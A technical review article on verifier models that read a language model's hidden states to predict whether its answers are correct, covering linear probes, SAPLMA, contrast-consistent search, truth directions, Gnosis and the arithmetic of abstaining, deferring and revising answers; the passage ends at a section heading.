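# Verifier models that read a language model's hidden states, and whether they make its answers more accurate

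## What a hidden-state verifier is and when it can raise accuracy

A hidden-state verifier is a small model that reads the internal numbers, or hidden states, of a large language model (the base model) and estimates whether its answer to a question is right. The base model can give fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations, and their wording often looks no different from that of correct answers. The hidden states sometimes do differ, and since about 2022 researchers have trained verifiers to detect the difference.

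A verifier only produces a score, so its effect on accuracy depends on how the system uses that score. If the system withholds every doubtful answer, it makes fewer false statements but also gives fewer correct answers. If the system gets a better answer from another source, it can end up with more correct answers than it started with. If the system pushes the base model towards a different answer, it will correct some mistakes but also make some correct answers wrong.

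Most of the evidence comes from models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed, so outside researchers cannot read their hidden states, and it is uncertain how far the findings apply to them.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer updates the vector and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that by the middle of the stack the vector at the last word of a question depends on the whole question. The vector that one layer leaves at one token is a hidden state. Ouro, the 2.6-billion-parameter model that Kirin (2026) examined in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, has 48 layers and hidden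 states 2,048 numbers long. (Ouro also runs its whole stack four times for each token, which most models do not do.)

After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities are an imperfect measure of confidence in an answer because they apply to the next token, not to the truth of the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Both are the same answer, and a model has to divide its probability between them. A verifier that reads the hidden states may find information that the conversion to probabilities discards.

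### The linear probe and how researchers train it

The simplest verifier is a linear probe, which consists of one formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. A probe on one of Ouro's hidden states would have 2,049 numbers to fit, compared with 2.6 billion in the model. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this formula, with a separate w and b for each layer, to estimate whether each option of a multiple-choice question is the correct one.

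Fitting w and b requires a set of questions with known answers. The researcher runs the base model on each question, saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and labels that vector 1 if the model's answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until p is high for the vectors labelled 1 and low for the rest. The base model's parameters stay frozen, so attaching the probe doesn't change its answers. The researcher then tests the probe on questions that were not used for fitting.

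In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied these steps to six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using an even simpler method to compute w. They set w to the difference between the average hidden state of the questions a model answered correctly and that of the questions it got wrong. A new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Scores from early layers predicted correctness poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle layers. About 160 labelled questions were enough to fit a robust probe, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. Fitting took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and nearly all the computation went into running the base models to collect hidden states.

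The labels, which mark each answer as correct or incorrect, need more care than the formula. When Kirin limited the model to 224 tokens on a set of grade-school math problems, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct. A probe fitted to the labels from the 224-token run would largely have learned which solutions exceed the limit. Kirin also traced inflated results in an earlier paper to rows built from the same item appearing in both the training and the test data. Careful experiments avoid this by splitting their data by question.

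### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually grade a verifier by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score is halved and a 0.9 becomes 0.45. But halving the scores destroys calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A perfectly calibrated model is right on exactly 75% of the answers to which it gives 75% confidence, as Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked OpenAI models to state their confidence as a percentage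 and found that the models consistently overstated it. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration with a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into ten groups of equal size, take the gap in each group between the average prediction and the share that proved correct, and average the ten gaps.

An engineer who has labelled examples of the same kind of question can tune the threshold above which the system answers by trial, and then only the verifier's ranking of answers matters. A preset rule such as "answer only above 0.9" needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time.

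### Reading the question, reading the answer, reading only text

Some verifiers use only the question, before the model starts its answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a direction in the hidden state at the question's last token to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On trivia questions, this reached an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the model. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657 on the same task, so part of any such score can come from longer tasks being harder.

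A verifier that also reads the answer has more information, but the system must generate the answer first. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer and runs each question and answer through the model together. It then fits a logistic regression to the last token's hidden state at every layer and keeps the layer with the best AUROC on a development set. The first truth classifiers, including SAPLMA, also read finished statements. A question-only verifier gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can identify risky questions but can't pick the best of five answers. The relevant measure for choosing among answers is within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question.

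Kirin's probe falls between the two designs. It reads the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, using only solutions that have not stated an answer by then. On synthetic logic puzzles it scored 0.758, while token probabilities scored 0.515. On another 1,164 questions, however, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did.

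A text-based judge sees only the question, or the question and answer, and has no access to hidden states. It can be a separate language model or a simple classifier that uses a numerical summary of the question's text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained such classifiers to compare with the hidden-state direction. Both methods were trained on trivia, and there the best text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. On questions about which country a city lies in, which neither had trained on, the direction scored 0.73 to 0.88 and the text classifier 0.66 to 0.71. This suggests that the hidden-state signal transfers better to new kinds of question, at least factual ones. On grade-school mathematics, the trivia-trained direction scored only 0.50 to 0.60, close to guessing, and the text classifier did no better.

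### An early form: predicting "I know"

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pulls the prediction towards two thirds. They attached an extra output to the model and read the prediction from it at the last token of the question. They fine-tuned the whole model along with this output, so in that respect it was not a probe in today's sense.

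On held-out trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. It transferred unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages from stories, compared with 0.853 when the training also included LAMBADA. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were far off, with an average squared error of 0.194. That error fell to 0.042 when the training also included arithmetic.

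P(IK) also depended on the text in the prompt. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. This suggests that P(IK) doesn't measure only how obscure a topic is. Kadavath and colleagues also compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right, but only by about six percentage points. Much of P(IK) seems to reflect how hard a question is in general, with a smaller part specific to the model.

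The same paper introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Unlike P(IK), which needs only the question, P(True) requires a proposed answer.

Fine-tuning the whole model can damage its ability to solve problems, a risk that a probe on a frozen model avoids. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide between solving a problem and delegating it. Models trained to output only the decision kept on average just 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct decisions, avoided this loss and also judged better than a probe on the frozen model. On mathematics, two small models trained this way had macro F1 scores, which weight both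 kinds of decision equally, of 0.84 and 0.85, against 0.70 and 0.71 for the probe.

### Five uses, and two kinds of accuracy

Engineers have used verifiers' scores in five ways. A system can sample several answers and return the one with the highest score. It can abstain, replacing a low-scoring answer with "I don't know". It can pass the question to a stronger model, a search engine or a person. It can steer the base model by altering its hidden states while it runs to produce a different answer. Developers can also train the base model with the scores as a reward, to improve later answers without having to check them.

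A fair comparison of these uses must distinguish overall accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, from conditional accuracy, the share answered correctly among the questions the system chose to answer. Wei and colleagues report both for SimpleQA, their set of 4,326 short factual questions, as "overall correct" and "correct given attempted".

Overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions can rank models differently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tested models on 2,104 factual questions without access to search. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of them correctly and its GPT-5 answered 55.7%, but GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions while o3 declined 1.9%. On the questions each attempted, GPT-5 was right more often, by 64.3% to 58.2%. GPT-5 mini was also slightly ahead of GPT-5.1 on attempted questions, by 49.6% to 48.7%, but it declined about two thirds of the test, and its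 overall accuracy was 16.0% against 43.2% for GPT-5.1. Accuracy on attempted questions can therefore favor a model that declines often. Benchmarks that mark answers only as right or wrong reward guessing instead, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a false answer.

### One thousand questions

If a base model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, a verifier that flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones will flag 420 of the 600 wrong answers and 40 of the 400 right ones, or 460 in all. Of the 540 answers it doesn't flag, 360 are right. This is a good verifier, with an AUROC of about 0.90 if the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, a verifier with an AUROC of 0.80 that also flagged 10% of the right answers would catch only 46% of the wrong ones.

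| What the system does with the 460 flagged answers | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Overall accuracy | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns them anyway | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Withholds them | 360 | 180 | 460 | 36% | 67% |
| Passes them to a source that gets half of them right | 590 | 410 | 0 | 59% | 59% |
| Makes the model revise them (10% of wrong ones repaired, 25% of right ones broken) | 432 | 568 | 0 | 43% | 43% |

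Withholding raises conditional accuracy from 40% to 67% but lowers overall accuracy from 40% to 36%. No verifier can raise overall accuracy by withholding answers, because withholding adds no correct answers and each false alarm removes one. Withholding may still be worthwhile if wrong answers are penalized. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −p for a wrong one. Under this score, withholding loses 40 points and avoids 420p in penalties, so it raises the total when p is greater than about 0.1.

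A third common metric favors withholding answers even more strongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, defines a model's hallucination rate as its incorrect answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including refusals. In the example, withholding cuts that rate from 100% to 28%, even though the number of correct answers falls. A model can get a low rate by declining often as well as by knowing a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the test, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind the leaders at 8%.

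If the other source gets half of the flagged questions right, passing them on gives 360 + 230 = 590 correct answers. Only 40 of the 460 flagged answers were right, so any source that gets more than 8.7% of the flagged questions right raises overall accuracy. Sending every question to a source that gets half of them right would yield 500 correct answers, 90 fewer than sending it only the flagged ones. The gain depends on the source's accuracy on the flagged questions, which may be lower than its benchmark score because those questions are likely to be harder than average.

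Revision has the thinnest margin. Call the share of flagged wrong answers that become right the repair rate, r, and the share of flagged right answers that become wrong the damage rate, d. A wrong answer that changes into another wrong answer leaves accuracy where it was. The gain in correct answers is then

gain = 420 × r − 40 × d

With a repair rate of 10% and a damage rate of 25%, the gain is 42 − 10 = 32 answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calculates the gain the same way for models that revise their own work, subtracting right-to-wrong changes from wrong-to-right ones. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) calls the repair rate "correction" and the damage rate "corruption".

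The general form needs three more letters. Let a be the base model's accuracy, t the share of wrong answers the verifier flags, and f the share of right answers it flags by mistake. Per question asked, revision adds (1 − a) × t × r correct answers and destroys a × f × d. It breaks even when the two are equal, so it helps only if

r / d > [a / (1 − a)] × [f / t]

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4 and the right-hand side is 0.67 × 0.14, or about 0.095, so the condition holds. Without the verifier, the model revises every answer, so f and t are both 1 and the right-hand side rises to 0.67. The condition then fails, and revision repairs 60 answers but breaks 100, a net loss of 40. With the verifier, there is a net gain of 32, almost entirely because fewer right answers get revised. This calculation favors the verifier by assuming that revision breaks flagged right answers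 at the same rate as other right answers. Flagged ones are probably shakier and may break more easily, so an experimenter has to measure d on the flagged right answers.

The factor a / (1 − a) grows with the base model's accuracy, so revision is less likely to help a strong model. If the base model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, the same verifier flags 70 wrong answers and 90 right ones, and the same reviser repairs 7 and breaks 22 or 23. With these rates, revision lowers accuracy once the base model passes 74%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* describes the same base-rate effect and notes that it especially affects reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test meant to be hard. At that accuracy, the same verifier and reviser would cause a net loss of about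 five correct answers per 1,000 questions. If the verifier's false-alarm rate were halved to 5%, revision would help base models with accuracy up to about 85%.

Kirin used a probe to choose which of a model's answers to withhold, and accuracy on the remaining 70% rose by 4.2 points. Every attempt to make the same model produce better answers failed, including steering along directions taken from probes, extra computation for questions the probe marked as hard, and a small trained add-on. These failures cover only one family of small models and the methods Kirin tried.

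A measured gain from revision can come from formatting rather than better answers. Grading programs extract the final answer from a model's text, and they mark a correct answer wrong if its format is unexpected. If the revision states the same answer in a format the program can read, it is counted as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated the two effects in small and mid-sized models that revised their own answers, by separately examining the cases where the program could read both versions. In those cases the change in accuracy was small and stable, and essentially all of the swing between apparent gains and apparent losses came from formatting.

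## SAPLMA and the first classifiers of true and false statements

SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations) is an early verifier that many later researchers have copied, tested or attacked. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained it to estimate whether a sentence is true from the hidden state at the end of the sentence. They used two base models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, which are now several generations old.

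### The dataset, the network and the results

Azaria and Mitchell found no existing collection of clearly true or false sentences that covered separate topics, so they built one. It has 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they started from a table with one row per item. They used the values in a row to write a true sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapped in a value from another random row to write a false one, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

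The verifier is a small neural network that passes the 4,096 numbers of one hidden state through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, then through a sigmoid that gives a probability. It has about 1.1 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the same hidden state. Both base models have 32 layers, and Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate network for each of layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.

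Azaria and Mitchell always trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Memorising which cities lie in which countries would not help a network judge sentences about chemical elements, so success on the sixth topic suggests that the network detects a signal shared across topics. Half the sentences were true, so guessing gives 50%. On Llama 2, the middle layer worked best, with an average accuracy of 83.0%. Accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the models' training text covers cities more fully. On OPT, the 20th layer worked best, at 71.0%.

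The alternatives did much worse. The same network scored 54.3% when given sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. OPT itself scored 53.7% when asked to label a sentence after seeing three labelled examples. Comparing the probability OPT gave to a sentence after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 55.9%. These are weak baselines, since OPT was poor at judging sentences on request.

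A network with so many adjustable numbers might memorise its roughly 5,000 training sentences. To check, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels and trained the network again. It then fitted only 62.5% of the training sentences, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so the original network must have relied largely on real patterns in the hidden states.

They also tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences that OPT had written and three people had fact-checked. Using the best layer, SAPLMA reached only 63.6% accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.76. It called about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. Raising the threshold for calling a sentence true from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value they chose on a separate part of the data, increased accuracy to 71.3%. GPT-4, a stronger model that saw only the text, labelled 84.4% of the same sentences correctly.

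### Contrast-consistent search

SAPLMA needs labelled sentences. A few months earlier, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that works without labels. CCS relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

The method starts from yes-no questions. It writes each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and saves the hidden state at the end of each version. The two versions always differ in their last word, which would give a probe an easy but useless way to tell them apart. To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" version and the average "No" hidden state from every "No" version. A linear probe then gives the two versions scores p⁺ and p⁻, and an optimiser adjusts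 the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, but on its own it would allow a probe to score everything 0.5. The second term prevents this by penalising the smaller score. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04, and scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0 + 0.0001. The loss is calculated without correct answers, so it can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore measured each probe's accuracy both ways and kept the higher result.

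Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, which they rewrote as choices between two answers. Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own output probabilities, after correcting for a bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its hidden states stayed above 80%. On GPT-J, the only model tested that generates text the way today's chatbots do, CCS reached 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for the output probabilities.

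### Linear truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether a single direction in the hidden states could separate true statements from false ones across very different sentences. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and wrote simple statements that the models were unlikely to get wrong, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Some of their datasets contained negated versions of the statements in others.

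To find out which hidden states to read, they gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the states at the end of the sentence moved the verdict towards "TRUE", so they read the hidden state at the full stop. They calculated their direction as the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues later did with questions.

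In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. A direction that tracked only how probable the wording was would not explain the results. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the sentence false. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, the probes scored below chance on datasets of such statements.

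Marks and Tegmark also changed the hidden states to test whether the model used the direction. They took false statements about Spanish words and added a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations. This moved the 13-billion-parameter model's verdict 85% of the way from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. A direction from logistic regression on the same data moved it only 33% of the way. But a direction computed from likely and unlikely text, regardless of its truth, moved the verdict 70% of the way, and they could not fully explain why.

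### Sentences with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt SAPLMA for Meta's LLaMA 30b. The classifier was 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer, on affirmative sentences about scientific facts, a topic held out of its training. When they negated those sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. On negated sentences about companies, it was 43% to 56%.

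The probe's 37% accuracy is below the roughly 50% expected from a probe with no usable signal, because it tended to call true negations false and false negations true. Marks and Tegmark describe a feature that would produce this pattern, the close association between two things, such as Beijing and China. The association is present whether or not the sentence contains "not".

When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original science sentences and 550 negated company sentences to the training set, accuracy on the negated science sentences rose only slightly, to between 53% and 60%.

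CCS failed in a different way, by learning to detect the word "not". Its probes were trained on pairs of plain sentences and their negations, and reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, a pattern that satisfies the loss almost perfectly. Subtracting each group's average hidden state should have hidden the difference between the groups, but it did not here.

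Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such failures are to be expected because many properties obey the same logic as truth. For example, the probabilities that a claim is and is not "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1, so a probe for this property can satisfy the CCS loss as well as a probe for truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Labels don't remove the ambiguity either, because researchers can only label claims that people have already checked, and among those claims "true" and "easy to verify online" coincide almost completely.

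Better training sets can fix the problem with negation. Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a classifier to address the same problem in *Truth is Universal* (2024), and reported 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. The broader objection is harder to answer. Marks and Tegmark accept that they can't separate truth from common belief using their simple statements, and for a verifier that difference matters most when the base model repeats a popular mistake.

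### More plausible falsehoods

A random row of a table often yields an absurd sentence, such as SAPLMA's false statement "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would be unlikely to write unprompted. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) closely reproduced SAPLMA's original results and then made the test harder.

They chose false statements by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a sentence is to a model. For each fact, they wrote out the sentence with every alternative value in the data table and computed its perplexity. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the least surprising tenth, which they took as a sign that the model had learned it. They then drew a false version at random, favouring the least surprising, from those with a perplexity less than 10% above the true version's. The table gives SAPLMA's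 accuracy on layer 16 of Llama 2-7b. In both cases, SAPLMA was trained on the original sentences.

| Held-out topic | Original false statements | More plausible false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% |
| Chemical elements | 70% | 68% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% |
| Average | 83% | 74% |

Most of the signal remained, but the drop is notable because leaving out facts the model seemed not to know should have made the test easier. The figures for animals and elements are each based on fewer than 120 sentences.

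Servedio and colleagues then replaced the templates with the models' own answers. They took trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, asked each model every question ten times, and had GPT-4o mini mark the answers. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. Even when SAPLMA was trained on answers of this kind, its average accuracy was only 56% to 59%, and tuning the threshold did not help.

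This figure is low partly because of how the questions were selected. Each question had about as many right answers as wrong ones, so recognising hard questions did not help the classifier. The test therefore comes close to measuring how well the classifier ranks right answers above wrong ones for the same question.

### New tasks and new wordings

Probes trained on a model's own answers can do considerably better when the questions are not selected in this way. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely on ten datasets and trained linear probes to predict errors. The probes' performance depended heavily on which token they read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", which determines whether the response is correct. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA,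 probes had an AUROC of 0.71 on the last token of the response and 0.85 on the last token of the exact answer. On mathematics, the figures were 0.74 and 0.92.

When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, the probes usually scored above 0.5. This is not strong evidence for a general truth signal, because the probes mostly did no better than a score computed from the model's output probabilities. The measure was also generous. It counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as a success, because the signal was present with its sign reversed, but an engineer using the probe on unlabelled questions would not know to reverse it. Probes did transfer between tasks that call on similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

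Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a similar pattern in 11 models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. This suggests that a probe can learn more than which claims people commonly believe, at least when its training data contains popular errors. Probes trained on a single dataset scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models of a billion parameters or more. The answers came from the datasets rather than from the models.

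In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) looked for a labelling method that would let a probe trained on one dataset work on others. They sampled answers from three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and added the word "True" or "False" after each one. The probe had to predict whether the added word correctly described the answer. Right and wrong answers each appeared with "True" as often as with "False", so the probe could not infer the label from the answer's length or phrasing alone.

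Trained only on TriviaQA, these probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, a second question set, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They beat ordinary right-or-wrong probes in five of six such tests. For Gemma-2-2b-it on HaluEval, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.74. The new labels may not account for all of the improvement, because the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. Even the improved probes miss many errors.

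There is less evidence on how rewording affects the scores. Azaria and Mitchell published a few examples from OPT, in which SAPLMA gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99, the same sentence with a misspelt surname 0.71, and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" 0.05. Bhandari and colleagues cite 2025 work by Haller and colleagues that found truth probes sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) showed that the text before a sentence also affects the scores of such probes in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

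### From judging sentences to improving answers

Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a system could delete a sentence that SAPLMA scored as false and generate a new one, but they did not test whether this produces more correct statements. High accuracy in classifying sentences from a table would not show that it does.

One obstacle is that a model's own errors are the false statements it rated probable enough to write, rather than a random sample of falsehoods. If its training text led it to a wrong answer, its hidden states may contain the same mistake, so the verifier would have no sign of the error to detect. Results for Llama 2 fell from 83% on random falsehoods to 74% on plausible ones and 59% on its own answers, although the last test also changed the subject matter and the training data.

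Detecting an error also doesn't usually reveal the correct answer. For example, rejecting 34 as hydrogen's atomic number leaves 117 other possibilities. On yes-no questions, however, rejecting one answer selects the other, so CCS could use the hidden states directly to improve accuracy, by four points on average. On open questions, the system needs another source for the correct answer.

The less accurate the verifier, the better the source of replacement answers must be. Suppose that half of 1,000 answers are right and that the verifier errs equally often on right and wrong ones. At 83% accuracy, it flags 415 wrong answers and 85 right ones, so replacing the flagged answers raises overall accuracy if the source gets more than 17% of those questions right. At 59%, it flags 295 wrong answers and 205 right ones, and the source must get more than 41% right.

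On the questions that Servedio and colleagues selected, the base model could supply the replacement answers itself, because it is right about half the time. Replacing each flagged answer with one new sample would raise accuracy from 50% to about 54.5%, even with a verifier that is right only 59% of the time. Resampling gains nothing on questions the model never answers correctly. Orgad and colleagues found that repeated wrong answers are also hard to recognise from the hidden states. When they trained probes to identify patterns across 30 sampled answers, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

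## Gnosis and how complex a verifier needs to be

Most of the probes covered so far read a single hidden state at one token. But a worked answer to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, and a mistake in the middle may leave little trace at the end. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) introduced Gnosis, a verifier that reads every token of the question and the answer. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that elaborate designs are mostly unnecessary, because a well-fitted linear formula did at least as well as every more complex method they tried on a single layer.

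### From a whole answer to one score

Gnosis takes as input the final-layer hidden state of every token and a set of attention maps. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which control how much information each token takes from each earlier token. For a text of S tokens, each head's attention weights form an S-by-S map.

Both inputs grow with the text, so Gnosis first shrinks them to a fixed size. It pools the sequence of hidden states into 192 positions. It takes the attention maps from one layer in five and pools each map into a 256-by-256 grid.

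Separate encoders then process the hidden states and the attention maps. The hidden-state encoder mixes each position with its neighbours at several distances, compares all 192 positions with one another, and condenses them into one short vector. The attention encoder describes each map with a small image-recognition network and a few fixed statistics, such as how widely the attention spreads and how much of it stays near the current token. It arranges these descriptions by layer and head, mixes them, and condenses them into a second vector. A final small network combines the two vectors and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters in total, and the base model stays frozen.

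Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate copy of Gnosis for each base model, using that model's own answers to about 14,000 competition mathematics problems and 40,000 TriviaQA questions. For the largest base model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost $25.

### Results on trivia questions

The table gives AUROC on 18,000 held-out TriviaQA questions, excluding those the base model did not answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong Google model of 2025, graded each answer from 0 to 1 after reading only the text. The Skywork reward models are 8-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on preferences between answers. The last column uses the average probability the base model gave to its own tokens, which takes no extra computation.

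| Base model | Questions answered correctly | Gnosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better Skywork model | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 54% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 57% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 64% | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Gemini did better than Gnosis on the weakest model, perhaps because it knew the answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter model got wrong. Its lead disappeared as the base models improved. It also beat Gnosis on gpt-oss-20B's mathematics, 0.92 to 0.85. On gpt-oss-20B's trivia answers, Gnosis was only 0.04 ahead of the token probabilities that the model already produces, compared with 0.24 for Qwen3 1.7B. One model is too few to establish a trend, but this result is a reason not to assume that the large gains carry over to stronger models.

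The comparison with the judges also favours Gnosis because it was trained on tens of thousands of labelled answers from the same base model to the same kind of question, and the judges were not.

On Qwen3 1.7B, Ghasemabadi and Niu also tested a simpler probe, a small neural network that reads only the hidden state of the final answer token. It scored 0.71 on trivia and 0.86 on mathematics, compared with 0.87 and 0.95 for Gnosis. Removing the attention maps from Gnosis left its trivia score at 0.87 and lowered its mathematics score to 0.92.

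The way a verifier combines tokens seems to matter more. When Ghasemabadi and Niu averaged all the hidden states and gave the average to a small network, the AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.92 to 0.82. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the related task of predicting which option a reasoning model will eventually choose. Probes on single tokens performed near chance, while probes that learned which tokens to weight succeeded. For short answers, picking the right token may bring much of the same benefit, since Orgad and colleagues' linear probes improved greatly when they read the exact answer.

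### Speed, sibling models and unfinished answers

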